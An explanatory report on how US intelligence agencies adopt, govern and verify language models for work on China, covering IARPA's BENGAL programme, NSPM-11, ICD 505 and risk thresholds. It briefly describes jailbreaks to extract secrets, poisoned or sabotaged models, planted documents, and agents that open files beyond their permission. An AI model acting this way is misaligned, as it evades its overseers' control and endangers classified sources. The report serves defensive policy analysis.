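# Trust and verification of AI in US intelligence work on China

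## What US intelligence agencies want from AI on China, and why they doubt it

The US intelligence community is the group of 18 government agencies and offices that gather secret and public information about foreign countries and explain it to the president, other officials and the armed forces. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets policy for all of them. In recent years these agencies have been adopting language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to requests. China is a large part of the reason, because the agencies hold more material on it than their staff can read. They want software to search, translate and summarise this material and to help judge what it means.

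The agencies also doubt whether they can trust the software. A sentence invented by AI in an intelligence report could mislead a president, and a tool that reads secrets could leak them. Much of the evidence on how well the tools work is classified. The public evidence consists of officials' speeches and interviews, the plans of unclassified research programmes, and experiments on commercial models. These sources differ in weight. A speech by a CIA official, for example, is good evidence of what the CIA intends but weak evidence of how accurate its tools are.

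### The agencies and their work

Three intelligence-collecting agencies matter most here. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits foreigners who have access to secrets, mostly overseas and often under cover, and is also the intelligence community's main centre for analysis. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses satellite and other imagery to work out what is where on the earth's surface. ODNI coordinates the agencies and sets standards. Its small research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), pays universities and companies for research that the agencies may later use.

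In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate both the sensing and the "sense-making" to intelligence officers.

Suppose the White House wants to know whether China is about to move missiles to a new base. A CIA source passes on an officer's remark, NSA intercepts a message about rail transport, and NGA has a photograph of fresh concrete. Analysts translate this raw reporting, ask how the source could know and why the source might lie, look for other explanations, and write an assessment that gives their key judgments and how sure they are of them. Colleagues review the draft before it goes to policymakers.

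Intelligence analysts usually work with information that is incomplete and mixed with material that doesn't belong. In *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, Bajak (2024) quotes Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, who compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing your pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle.

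### Why China creates demand for AI

Much of the demand comes from the volume of material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that the agency processes huge amounts of foreign-language material, including video. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) describes the CIA using AI to sort this material by importance, transcribe it and translate it. Imagery is also backlogged, and Bajak reported that an NGA official said in 2024 that the government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet. The agency was seeking a new kind of model that could answer spoken or typed questions from its pictures. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA cybersecurity chief's statement that AI can speed up work that takes days or weeks.

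China also has more intelligence staff than the United States. Mulchandani told Bloomberg in January 2024 that AI was a way to compete despite that advantage, because people are "hard to scale". Bloomberg gave no figure for the gap.

The Washington Times (2025) noted that Chinese researchers also keep many details of their AI work secret. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis told the paper that US intelligence had not historically watched technological and economic targets well enough. When a government hides a programme, analysts have to infer it from scattered traces, which means searching through even more material.

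A 2019 operation called Sable Spear shows what officials hoped to gain. A contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI to search mostly internet and dark-web data for people involved in the Chinese trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Bajak reports that, compared with human-only analysis, it found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce. It also used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT. These are counts of leads, and Bajak does not report how many of the extra names held up under investigation. An AI search that flagged people too readily would also produce a longer list.

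### How a language model answers, and why it can be wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly. Training therefore favours true statements only as far as the text and the scores do. If an analyst asks who commands a particular Chinese naval base, the right name will probably be the most likely one if it appeared many times in the training text. Otherwise, the model may decline to answer, or it may produce a plausible but wrong name in an equally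 fluent sentence. Giving the model documents helps, but it still generates its answer in the same way and can add or change something.

Researchers call such false or invented statements hallucinations. In *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026), Dilek Hakkani-Tur, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, divides them into factual hallucinations, which contradict what is known about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict earlier parts of the conversation. Hakkani-Tur says that models that generate dialogue invent speakers' names and details and fill gaps with assumptions, and that the problem is worse in longer dialogues. A model with the same fault that summarized intercepted calls for an intelligence agency might credit a remark to the wrong Chinese official. That error may not contradict any known fact about the world, so only someone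 who checks the transcript will catch it.

### The worries of 2024

When Bloomberg reported on US intelligence agencies' AI plans in January 2024, officials wanted an edge over China but feared that a language model would expose national secrets or generate fake data. "There are a lot of unknowns," said Tim McKinnon, a data scientist who was then running an IARPA programme on the problem. He said a user might trick a model into revealing classified information, known as a jailbreak, or a compromised model might elicit information from the user. He also wanted protection against "poisoned" models, which somebody has corrupted in training.

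Agencies still went ahead with experiments. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the intelligence community were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions through a chatbot. Mulchandani would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Mulchandani advised treating the models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also of making things up, and said analysts had to know for certain where each piece of information came from.

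John Beieler, the AI chief at ODNI, also said that nobody could delete one piece of information from a trained model and guarantee that it was gone. If an agency let a model learn something it should not hold, such as private data about an American, it might have no sure way to remove it. Bajak gave this as one reason the intelligence community was not yet moving fast.

### BENGAL, the research programme on trust

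McKinnon's programme was BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. IARPA presented it to prospective bidders on October 24, 2023, and took proposals until February 9, 2024. McKinnon's *BENGAL Program Overview* (2023) described it as a "super seedling", a short programme meant to find out whether an idea merits a bigger one. Its stated aim was to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt". It would have two 12-month phases, with at most $4 million for each team. In phase A, a team would prove its concept. IARPA could then fund phase B, in which the team would build a demonstration. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023) likened the eventual product to an anti-virus scan for language models.

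One of the original plan's four topics was bias. A model with a single slant may hide relevant material and leave an analyst with only one reading of an event, so IARPA asked for ways to measure slant and to make models produce contrasting readings, such as how a particular organisation would interpret the event.

McKinnon described a trade-off in preventing hallucination. Developers can restrict a model to statements that a trusted document supports, or even to quotations. This prevents a lot of invention, but it also prevents inference, which is much of what analysts do. In the missile example above, no document states that the missiles are about to move. An analyst infers it from the remark, the rail message and the concrete. BENGAL therefore sought methods that reduce false statements while keeping sound inferences, and measures of confidence that users could understand.

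To protect secrets, IARPA wanted ways to make a model "unlearn" a sensitive document and to remove clues to a report's source while keeping its meaning. It also wanted to detect aggregation, in which someone assembles a secret from individually harmless facts. A tool might estimate from a series of questions how likely the user is to be working towards a particular secret. It might also check the model's side of the conversation for signs that the model is drawing secrets out of the user.

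The remaining topic was poor or poisoned sources. Analysts often have to rely on incomplete or deliberately misleading outlets because little else exists. IARPA asked for methods that rate a source's reliability, infer its intentions, measure how far other sources corroborate it, and extract what is usable. The problem applies directly to China, where state media are slanted but hard to do without. IARPA's *BENGAL* page now lists hallucination, information flow and poor sources, but no longer lists bias.

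Each team proposes its own tasks, measures and numerical targets, and must explain why the targets are hard to reach with current methods. Testing takes place three times in each phase. The team evaluates its own system, and an independent group then checks the results at the team's site and repeats the evaluation on its own computers. IARPA uses the scores to decide which teams go on to phase B. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is now the independent tester.

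This design guards well against a team that misreports its scores or whose software works only when the team runs it. It is weaker against a badly chosen test, because the teams supply the data the independent group uses to check them, and no shared task allows comparison between teams. The teams also may not use classified information, so those working on leaks have to build an unclassified imitation of a secure setting. Even a very good BENGAL score would not show how well a method performs on classified reporting about China.

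The programme also started later than the summer 2024 kick-off McKinnon had planned. That year IARPA's director, Rick Muller, told a conference that the agency had chosen its teams, and Hansen (2024), reporting on the speech for the trade outlet MeriTalk, wrote that BENGAL had begun. But IARPA now gives 2026 as the start, as does Adams's account of one of the teams, so 2026 is the better-supported date. A full two-year programme would then end in 2028. Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California lead the work.

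IARPA has posted no test results on its programme page, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team is meeting its targets. The Columbia team, which includes Hakkani-Tur and a colleague at Illinois, Heng Ji, is trying to recognise when a model has not learned enough to answer a question. It tracks how consistent the model's answers stay as temperature changes, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. An answer based on something the model has learned should generally stay the same, while a guess should vary. Hakkani-Tur told Adams that this works better than standard methods based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. It still misses the worst case, a model that is confidently wrong at every temperature, which Hakkani-Tur said no current method detects. Ji pointed out that such an answer looks to the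 reader exactly like a confident correct one.

The team also found that models are more likely to agree with an earlier statement in a conversation when the text attributes it to a human. Adams gives no numbers for any of this, so the account is best read as a progress report.

A more measurable product came in October 2026 from researchers at Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, who acknowledged BENGAL funding. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting machine-written text, which could help an analyst judge whether people wrote a batch of online posts. The best detectors are neural networks that give a verdict without reasons. The researchers used a second network to break a language model's internal activity into separate features, had another AI system describe each feature in plain words, and discarded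 every feature whose description predicted its behaviour poorly. A simple classifier then made its decision from the remaining features. On text resembling the training data, the opaque detector did better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect) of 98.0 against 91.0. On one set of less familiar text, the readable version did better, scoring 92.2 against 75.2. An analyst can therefore get reasons without necessarily losing accuracy on new material. But the training data for these comparisons was in English, so the results don't show how well the method works on Chinese.

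### What the agencies do with AI now

The CIA adopted AI without waiting for BENGAL. In July 2025 Ellis told The Washington Times that the agency was using AI to digest large volumes of information, speed up translation and help officers plan operations, and was bringing models onto its classified networks. Ellis said staff who did not use them in their daily work would not succeed at the agency. A little over a year earlier, Mulchandani had declined to discuss major classified uses.

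Ellis gave the fullest public account of the CIA's plans in a speech in Washington on April 9, 2026. According to Politico's report of the speech, reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), the CIA tested 300 AI projects in 2025, on tasks such as translation and processing large datasets. Ellis said "AI co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends for analysts, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis insisted that the software would not do the analysts' thinking and that humans would make the key decisions. But drafting a key judgment comes close to making one, and an analyst who starts from a machine's draft may find it hard to say afterwards whether the conclusion was their own or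 the machine's.

Ellis expects that within a decade CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions, such as searching databases or changing files, over many steps.

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently produced its first AI-generated intelligence report. Politico called the report autonomous, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement, while Defense One wrote only that the agency had used AI to generate it. The difference matters because a report that nobody checks is a much larger step than a machine draft that analysts then check. Neither Politico nor Defense One reported the report's subject, what review it went through, or how many of the 300 projects worked well enough for the CIA to keep.

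The CIA also plans to buy AI from several vendors. The Pentagon had designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after it sought to limit military uses of its model. Ellis, without naming Anthropic, said the CIA could not let one company's "whims" constrain it. Using several vendors protects the agency if one of them refuses a request, but it also gives the agency more models to check.

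NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, directed agencies to buy and deploy the technology faster, and reorganisations followed that summer. CIA Director John Ratcliffe overhauled his agency's technology offices. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports his argument that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) lists quicker purchases of commercial technology and better exploitation of data among the aims. NSA is setting up new mission centres, including one for AI. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports a plan to begin in October and reach full operation in January 2027.

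### Four separate doubts

The worries officials have voiced since 2024 amount to four questions about any given tool, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

Testers can gauge an AI tool's accuracy by asking it questions whose answers they already know. Intelligence users also need to see what an answer is based on. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, told Bajak that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" as a reason.

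One reason for doubt is that an adversary may have tampered with the system. Good scores on ordinary questions do little to rule this out, because a competent saboteur would corrupt only the few answers that matter, perhaps those on a single Chinese weapons programme. An adversary could also achieve much the same effect without touching the model, by planting documents in the material it reads.

One concern is whether AI will leak secrets. A model can be accurate and free of sabotage and still reveal a source's identity to someone without clearance. Ordinary computer security also matters. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Nextgov, describes a break-in at an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts use to examine open-source material. The attackers are believed to have used an autonomous AI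 hacking tool. Officials reportedly said that classified systems were unaffected, and it is not known what, if anything, the attackers took. Even a list of American analysts' unclassified searches about China would show Beijing what they are focusing on.

Intelligence agencies need to know whether an AI system does only what its users have authorised. This mattered less when models only wrote text for a person to read. An agent with access to databases could return a correct, well-sourced answer after opening files it had no permission to open, and an analyst who saw only the answer would see nothing wrong. In 2024, Beieler worried about deploying a model and discovering two or three years later that it behaved in a way nobody had anticipated. The CIA plans for officers to manage whole teams of agents, which would create many more opportunities for such behaviour.

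## The rules an AI tool must satisfy

Suppose an officer at an intelligence agency wants to give China analysts a tool that translates and summarises Chinese military purchasing notices. Before analysts rely on it, the officer must check it against rules from Congress, the president and ODNI. The detailed rules on AI are less than two years old. They also fit together badly, because in June 2026 the president cancelled a memorandum that ODNI's rules depend on.

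### Who makes the rules

The Constitution and acts of Congress outrank all other rules for AI tools. One statute requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on how intelligence agencies buy, build and use AI, and to review or update them at least once a year, according to a summary by the website PolicyRisk. These policies should also cover, as far as possible, public AI models that agencies use in classified systems.

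Presidential orders come next. The main one on AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) followed a week later. It covers the cybersecurity of national security systems, the computer systems that the government uses for intelligence, military and classified work. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, whose members represent the Pentagon, ODNI, NSA and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies must obey the committee's directives. Unless the committee decides otherwise, their systems must also meet the security standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. In an emergency, NSA's director can order an agency to take any lawful action needed to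 protect a system. An agency could therefore have to remove an AI tool from a classified network for security reasons, even if the tool had passed every accuracy test.

The Director of National Intelligence also issues directives to the intelligence agencies. The one on AI is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines signed on January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration left office. Each agency then writes its own procedures. A presidential memorandum overrides an intelligence directive, and neither can override a statute.

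Some uses of AI fall partly or wholly outside ICD 505. If an analyst uses a free public chatbot on the same terms as everyone else, and no agency has modified it, only the directive's section on a common risk framework applies. The directive also exempts tests of a product an agency is considering buying, as long as the agency doesn't use it in operations. The officer with the purchasing-notice tool could therefore try it first and do most of the paperwork only if the trial went well.

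### The four pillars of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 groups its policy under four headings:

- Adoption: agencies must look for missions that AI could improve, remove unnecessary barriers to using it, and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies should take commercial or open-source systems from a range of suppliers and fit them to the intended use. Where security or the mission rules that out, they may customise a system or build their own.
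- Assurance: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test and verify them. Agencies must also ensure that no supplier or adversary can disable a system that staff depend on.
- Accountability: the heads of agencies remain responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful. Agencies may not use it for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, a promise that the privacy group EPIC has called lip service.

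The first and third pillars are in tension because testing takes time. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum says that the previous memorandum, NSM-25, burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) concludes that the new memorandum drops NSM-25's multi-layered reviews before deployment and treats speed and safety as parallel processes. Whether that works depends on the tool. If a tool only sorts public web pages, an agency can deploy it early and correct its mistakes as they turn up. But later testing can't undo the damage if a model leaks the identity of a source in China.

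In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policies themselves, particularly in the insistence that people stay accountable. Vinh Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads NSPM-11 as requiring speed and safeguards together. He also notes that the government under Biden relied on voluntary testing of advanced models through NIST, while NSPM-11 brings the testing inside the national security agencies and writes assurance into suppliers' contracts. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

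NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. An officer could therefore lose an accurate tool because of its supplier's conduct. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for reasons such as testing or an urgent operation, and must report it to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

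### Four properties and one tool

NSPM-11 defines each of the properties in its assurance pillar:

- Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is its ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", among them circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".
- Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
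- Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

Suppose the agency requires the purchasing-notice tool to name the product, the quantity and the buying unit correctly, and tests it on typed notices in standard Mandarin from one familiar website. If the tool gets every notice right, the test is good evidence that it is reliable for that job under those conditions.

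Then the Chinese military starts posting its notices as blurry scans full of new abbreviations, and the tool begins to confuse one missile part with another. The tool isn't robust, and the first test couldn't have revealed this because every notice in it was easy to read.

Next, the officer finds that some notices leave out the buying unit. The agency wants the tool to leave the unit blank, so it changes the instructions and then retrains the model. The tool still fills in the unit that usually buys that product. The agency can't steer the tool in this respect, however well the tool does on complete notices.

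Controllability depends partly on what the agency builds around the model, so even a flawless tool would fail this requirement if it kept no records. The agency has a good deal of control over even a poor tool if it logs every summary beside the original notice, checks a sample each week, and can switch the tool off and recall its bad summaries.

The definitions are loose. A tool counts as reliable if it meets its requirements, even undemanding ones. Robustness means maintaining "a level" of performance, which a consistently mediocre tool could do. The definition of steerability doesn't specify whose objectives count, so it could include a saboteur shaping a model's internal behaviour by planting hidden behaviour in it. Corrective action may come too late for an AI agent that can open hundreds of files before anyone looks at the log.

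The four properties also don't require a tool to show the evidence behind an answer, which intelligence users need. Protection against leaks is part of AI security, which is defined separately and covers a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability from design to deployment.

### Duties before a tool goes into use

ICD 505 requires ODNI to appoint a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and each agency to appoint its own. These officers sit on a council. The agency's chief AI officer oversees a system from its first use until its removal, so the officer with the purchasing-notice tool would have to satisfy that person.

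The agency needs a process for deciding whether an AI system suits a particular use, even if another agency already uses the system. Another agency's experience translating diplomatic cables with a model is helpful background, but it doesn't show whether the model can read missile-parts notices.

The agency must also enter the model in a registry, the intelligence community's central inventory of models. The community's chief AI officer designates the registry and decides what an entry contains. Agencies also have to track where a model came from throughout its life. If one agency discovered a hidden flaw in a model, a complete registry could show which other agencies were using it. But entries that are too sensitive to share may go into separate registries, so a search of the main one might be incomplete.

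An impact assessment comes next. For this, ICD 505 requires agencies to follow NSM-25 and its accompanying framework, along with guidance from ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer, but it doesn't describe the assessment's contents.

An agency may train or fine-tune a model only on synthetic data or on data that it obtained and used lawfully. ODNI's chief data officer must set minimum standards for documenting training data, including for models that agencies buy. Suppliers of commercial models may not be able or willing to say much about their training data, so the documentation requirement could be one of the harder ones to meet.

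### Duties while a tool is running

ICD 505 requires agencies to keep testing their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. Agencies must also audit their systems periodically for performance and compliance with the rules, and their staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive doesn't say how often audits must happen, and each agency audits the systems it uses.

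Anyone who wants to test a system by attacking it, for example by trying to trick a model into revealing secrets, needs advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer. Users must have a way to report bad outputs, and someone must respond to the reports. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of any expected system change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. If the change is unexpected, the agency must give notice as soon as practicable.

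ICD 505 also allows an agency to waive minimum risk management practices, as long as it reports the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within 3 days of granting or renewing it. That officer then makes the waiver available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The agency doesn't need permission from either officer, and the directive itself doesn't limit how long a waiver can last.

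### Duties for what a tool produces

An AI model may reproduce classified data that authorised users have exposed it to, so ICD 505 requires each agency's chief AI officer to judge whether a system has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" that data. If it does, all its output takes the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of any data it has been exposed to, unless established classification guidance supports a different marking. If it doesn't, staff classify its output as if a person had written it.

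If the agency fine-tuned the purchasing-notice tool on Top Secret intercepts to teach it military vocabulary, and then judged that it might reproduce them, even the tool's summary of a public web page would be Top Secret by default. Agencies that want output they can share widely therefore have good reason to keep secrets out of a model's training, or to run separate models at different levels of classification. Training a model on secrets is hard to reverse because it is difficult to delete anything from a trained model. ICD 505 includes no test for "reasonable potential" and directs the community's chief AI officer to develop guidelines.

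The directive also requires that recipients of intelligence data be told, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" it. It allows exceptions for operational reasons, security and the protection of sources and methods. The directive doesn't define "substantially". A report drafted entirely by a model clearly qualifies, but it's less clear whether the rule covers a report that an analyst wrote alone after a model chose which 40 of 10,000 documents to read. Choosing the documents may have influenced the conclusion more than polishing the prose would have.

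Intelligence staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. AI must enable and improve their decisions, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace its recommendations. Data should stay traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Where relevant, a tool must also let analysts meet the intelligence community's existing standards on analysis and sourcing.

These duties would apply to the AI-generated report that the CIA disclosed in April 2026. Even if no human helped write it, as some accounts said, someone at the agency was accountable for its conclusions. Its readers should also have known how the agency made it, unless one of the exceptions applied.

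### A directive that rests on a cancelled memorandum

President Biden issued NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, together with a framework for governing AI and managing its risks in national security. ICD 505 relies heavily on both. It requires the intelligence community's own risk framework to include at least the two documents' restrictions on using AI and their minimum risk management practices, and it requires agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with them. But NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

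It seems unlikely that the whole of ICD 505 has lapsed, although "associated guidance" could be read to include the directive itself. The directive builds on NSM-25 but also cites statutes as its authority, and ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it on July 30, 2026, eight weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11.

Another reading is that ODNI adopted the old practices as its own when it wrote them into its directive, and that they stay in force until ODNI changes them. This reading would give an officer clear instructions but preserve much of what the president meant to cancel.

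The most natural reading is that the directive survives but its references to NSM-25 no longer have any force. The registry, audits, repeated testing, notices to readers and rules on classification would continue, because ICD 505 sets them out in its own text. The impact assessment would remain compulsory but would lose much of its content. The waiver rule would have nothing to apply to, since an agency can't waive a minimum practice that no longer exists. A careful officer could still follow the old practices, which would take some extra time but be safe under any of these readings.

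ODNI doesn't appear to have resolved this. Its published copy of ICD 505 shows only one change, a technical amendment reflecting Trump's January 2025 orders on diversity programmes and gender, and the amended text still refers to NSM-25 throughout. In July 2026, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists gave the directive's date as January 17, 2025 and showed no later version. ODNI could have revised the directive since then, or revised it without posting the new version.

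NSPM-11 may explain the delay. It requires the heads of intelligence agencies to bring their policies into line, but only after the government issues the new guidance that the memorandum orders, and it sets no deadline for this step. ODNI can therefore wait for the new policy before it rewrites the old one. The law also requires a review of AI policies every year, but a review can end without any change.

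### What was due by October 2026

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until September 3, for some documents and 120 days, until October 3, for others. Four of these documents matter most to someone deciding whether a tool is fit to use.

| Document | Who must produce it | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | Issue by September 3 |
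| Classified annex on sensitive issues | Not named | Issue by September 3 |
| Standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI | The Secretary of War, through NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence | Submit for White House review by October 3 |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and NSA's director | Submit for White House review by October 3 |

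As of early December 2026, none of the four appears to be public, but that doesn't prove that anyone missed a deadline. The annex is classified. The testing methods and the strategy were due in October only for White House officials to review before publication, and the memorandum calls for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". The absence of the governance policy is the most significant, because the policy was due to be issued, not just reviewed, and is the document most likely to replace what agencies lost with NSM-25.

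The one clue to its contents is that NSPM-11 asks for it to stay as close as is appropriate to the rules for ordinary government systems, such as OMB's public memorandum M-25-21. An officer who needs rules to use in the meantime could start with that memorandum.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a list of recommended policies, had already called on ODNI to publish an Intelligence Community Standard on AI Assurance under ICD 505, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* and the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. An Intelligence Community Standard is more detailed than a directive. ODNI used one in December 2024 to set rules for citing open-source material and AI services, according to Federal News Network.

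The assurance standard doesn't appear to be public either, more than sixteen months after the Plan. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was still developing an AI policy framework and "accompanying standards". An official said the purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools. The article doesn't mention assurance, so the standards may or may not include the one the Plan ordered. NSPM-11 has since called for a strategy and testing methods that would address many of the same issues, and ODNI might reasonably wait for those first.

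### New names for the same bodies

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Anyone looking for these documents now has to search under both names. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. NSPM-11 and ICD 505 take their definition of AI from the same statute, so a tool that they covered in August is still covered.

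NSPM-11 put NSA's AI Security Center in charge of partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI. That centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both new names appear in NSA (2026), which the two centres and other bodies published on October 20. It lists ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its user's intent during testing. The guidance is public and useful to testers, but it is advisory and doesn't supply the standard testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered.

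The security centre's place within NSA may also change as the agency moves to its new mission centres. NSA's website lists the security centre under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the future of the Collaboration Center is unclear and that one of the new mission centres will be devoted to China.

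### No public error rates

The public rules name the properties an AI tool must have, but neither NSPM-11 nor ICD 505 gives a number for any of them. They set no maximum rate of false statements, no minimum test size and no required level of confidence in the result. The classified annex or an agency's internal procedures may contain such figures.

There are good reasons to leave numerical limits out of a rule for 18 agencies. A single limit on errors would be too strict for a tool that suggests which web pages to read first, or too loose for one that drafts a judgment about a missile launch. Models also improve quickly, so a figure that was demanding in 2025 might be easy to meet now. And an adversary who knew the exact threshold for an alarm could try to stay just below it.

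The lack of a published minimum test score matters more because the same memorandum presses agencies to adopt AI without delay. An officer whose tool gets the buying unit wrong in one notice out of 20 can call it reliable if the agency accepts that error rate. Another agency could reject the same tool on the same evidence, and neither would have broken a published rule. Congress or an inspector general could check whether an agency had registered the tool, tested it and reported its waivers, but they couldn't tell from the public rules whether the tool's test score was good enough.

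## Deciding how reliable a tool must be for a given use

The public rules set no maximum error rate, so an agency has to set its own for each use before it can call a tool reliable. A translation model that garbles one sentence in 50 may be good enough for choosing which Chinese documents a linguist should read, but not for translating a sentence that a president will act on.

### Three questions about a use

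An agency can sort uses by how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether a person can check the answer quickly. If a tool mislabels a field as a missile site, a satellite may waste a pass photographing it, but the satellite will pass over again. A leak of a source's name, however, is permanent. An analyst can check one picture in seconds, but has to read all 300 documents to confirm that a summary of them left out nothing important.

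| Use | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person check cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation triage (choosing which Chinese documents linguists read first) | Usually small | Usually, if the agency keeps the documents the tool ranked low | Yes for the documents it picks, no for the much larger pile it passes over |
| Imagery search (flagging possible missile sites) | Small for a false alarm that an analyst rejects, larger for a missed site | Often for a fixed site, less often for a mobile launcher | Yes for each alert, no for the ground without alerts |
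| Drafting a key judgment | Large, because policymakers may act on it | Only partly: the agency can correct the report but not the decisions | No, because a proper check repeats much of the analysis |
| Warning of an attack on Taiwan | Very large, for a false alarm or a missed attack | Probably not | Partly for an alert, if there is time, but not for silence |

In triage and imagery search, people see only some of the tool's mistakes. An analyst will reject a fish farm that the tool flags as a missile site, but nobody will look at a real site that it misses. An agency therefore needs separate limits for false alarms and misses.

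How reliable a tool must be also depends on what people do with its output. For example, a tool might report unusual activity at Chinese ports opposite Taiwan. If the alert only prompts an analyst to look at the latest pictures, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If the alert goes straight to the White House, a false alarm could lead the United States to move forces, and Beijing might take that as preparation for war.

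The level of detail a use requires also matters. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, points out that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets must tell a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, adds that images labelled in enough detail to train a tool to make such distinctions are hard to get and go out of date as adversaries modify and disguise their equipment.

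### When to use an answer without checking it

A short calculation turns these considerations into a number. Suppose an agency gains a benefit B from using a right answer, suffers a harm C from using a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses if it ignores the answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. On average, using the answer unchecked gains the agency

pB − (1 − p)C

This is above zero when

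p > C/(B + C)

If the harm from acting on a wrong answer equals the benefit from acting on a right one, the answer has to be more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the answer has to be more than 99% likely to be right.

The calculation is easiest when B and C are both amounts of time. If a correct machine summary saves an analyst 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 40 minutes to trace and repair, the summaries must be right more than 80% of the time. Nobody can measure the harm from a false warning of war in minutes, but officials can still ask how many right answers would make up for one wrong one. If they say 99, they have chosen a threshold of 99%.

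Suppose each check reduces the agency's gain by K and, for now, catches every error. The agency gains B when the answer is right, which happens with probability p, and discards wrong answers, so its average gain is pB − K. Checking is better than ignoring the tool when p is above K/B, and better than using the answer unchecked when p is below 1 − K/C, where C is the loss from using a wrong answer.

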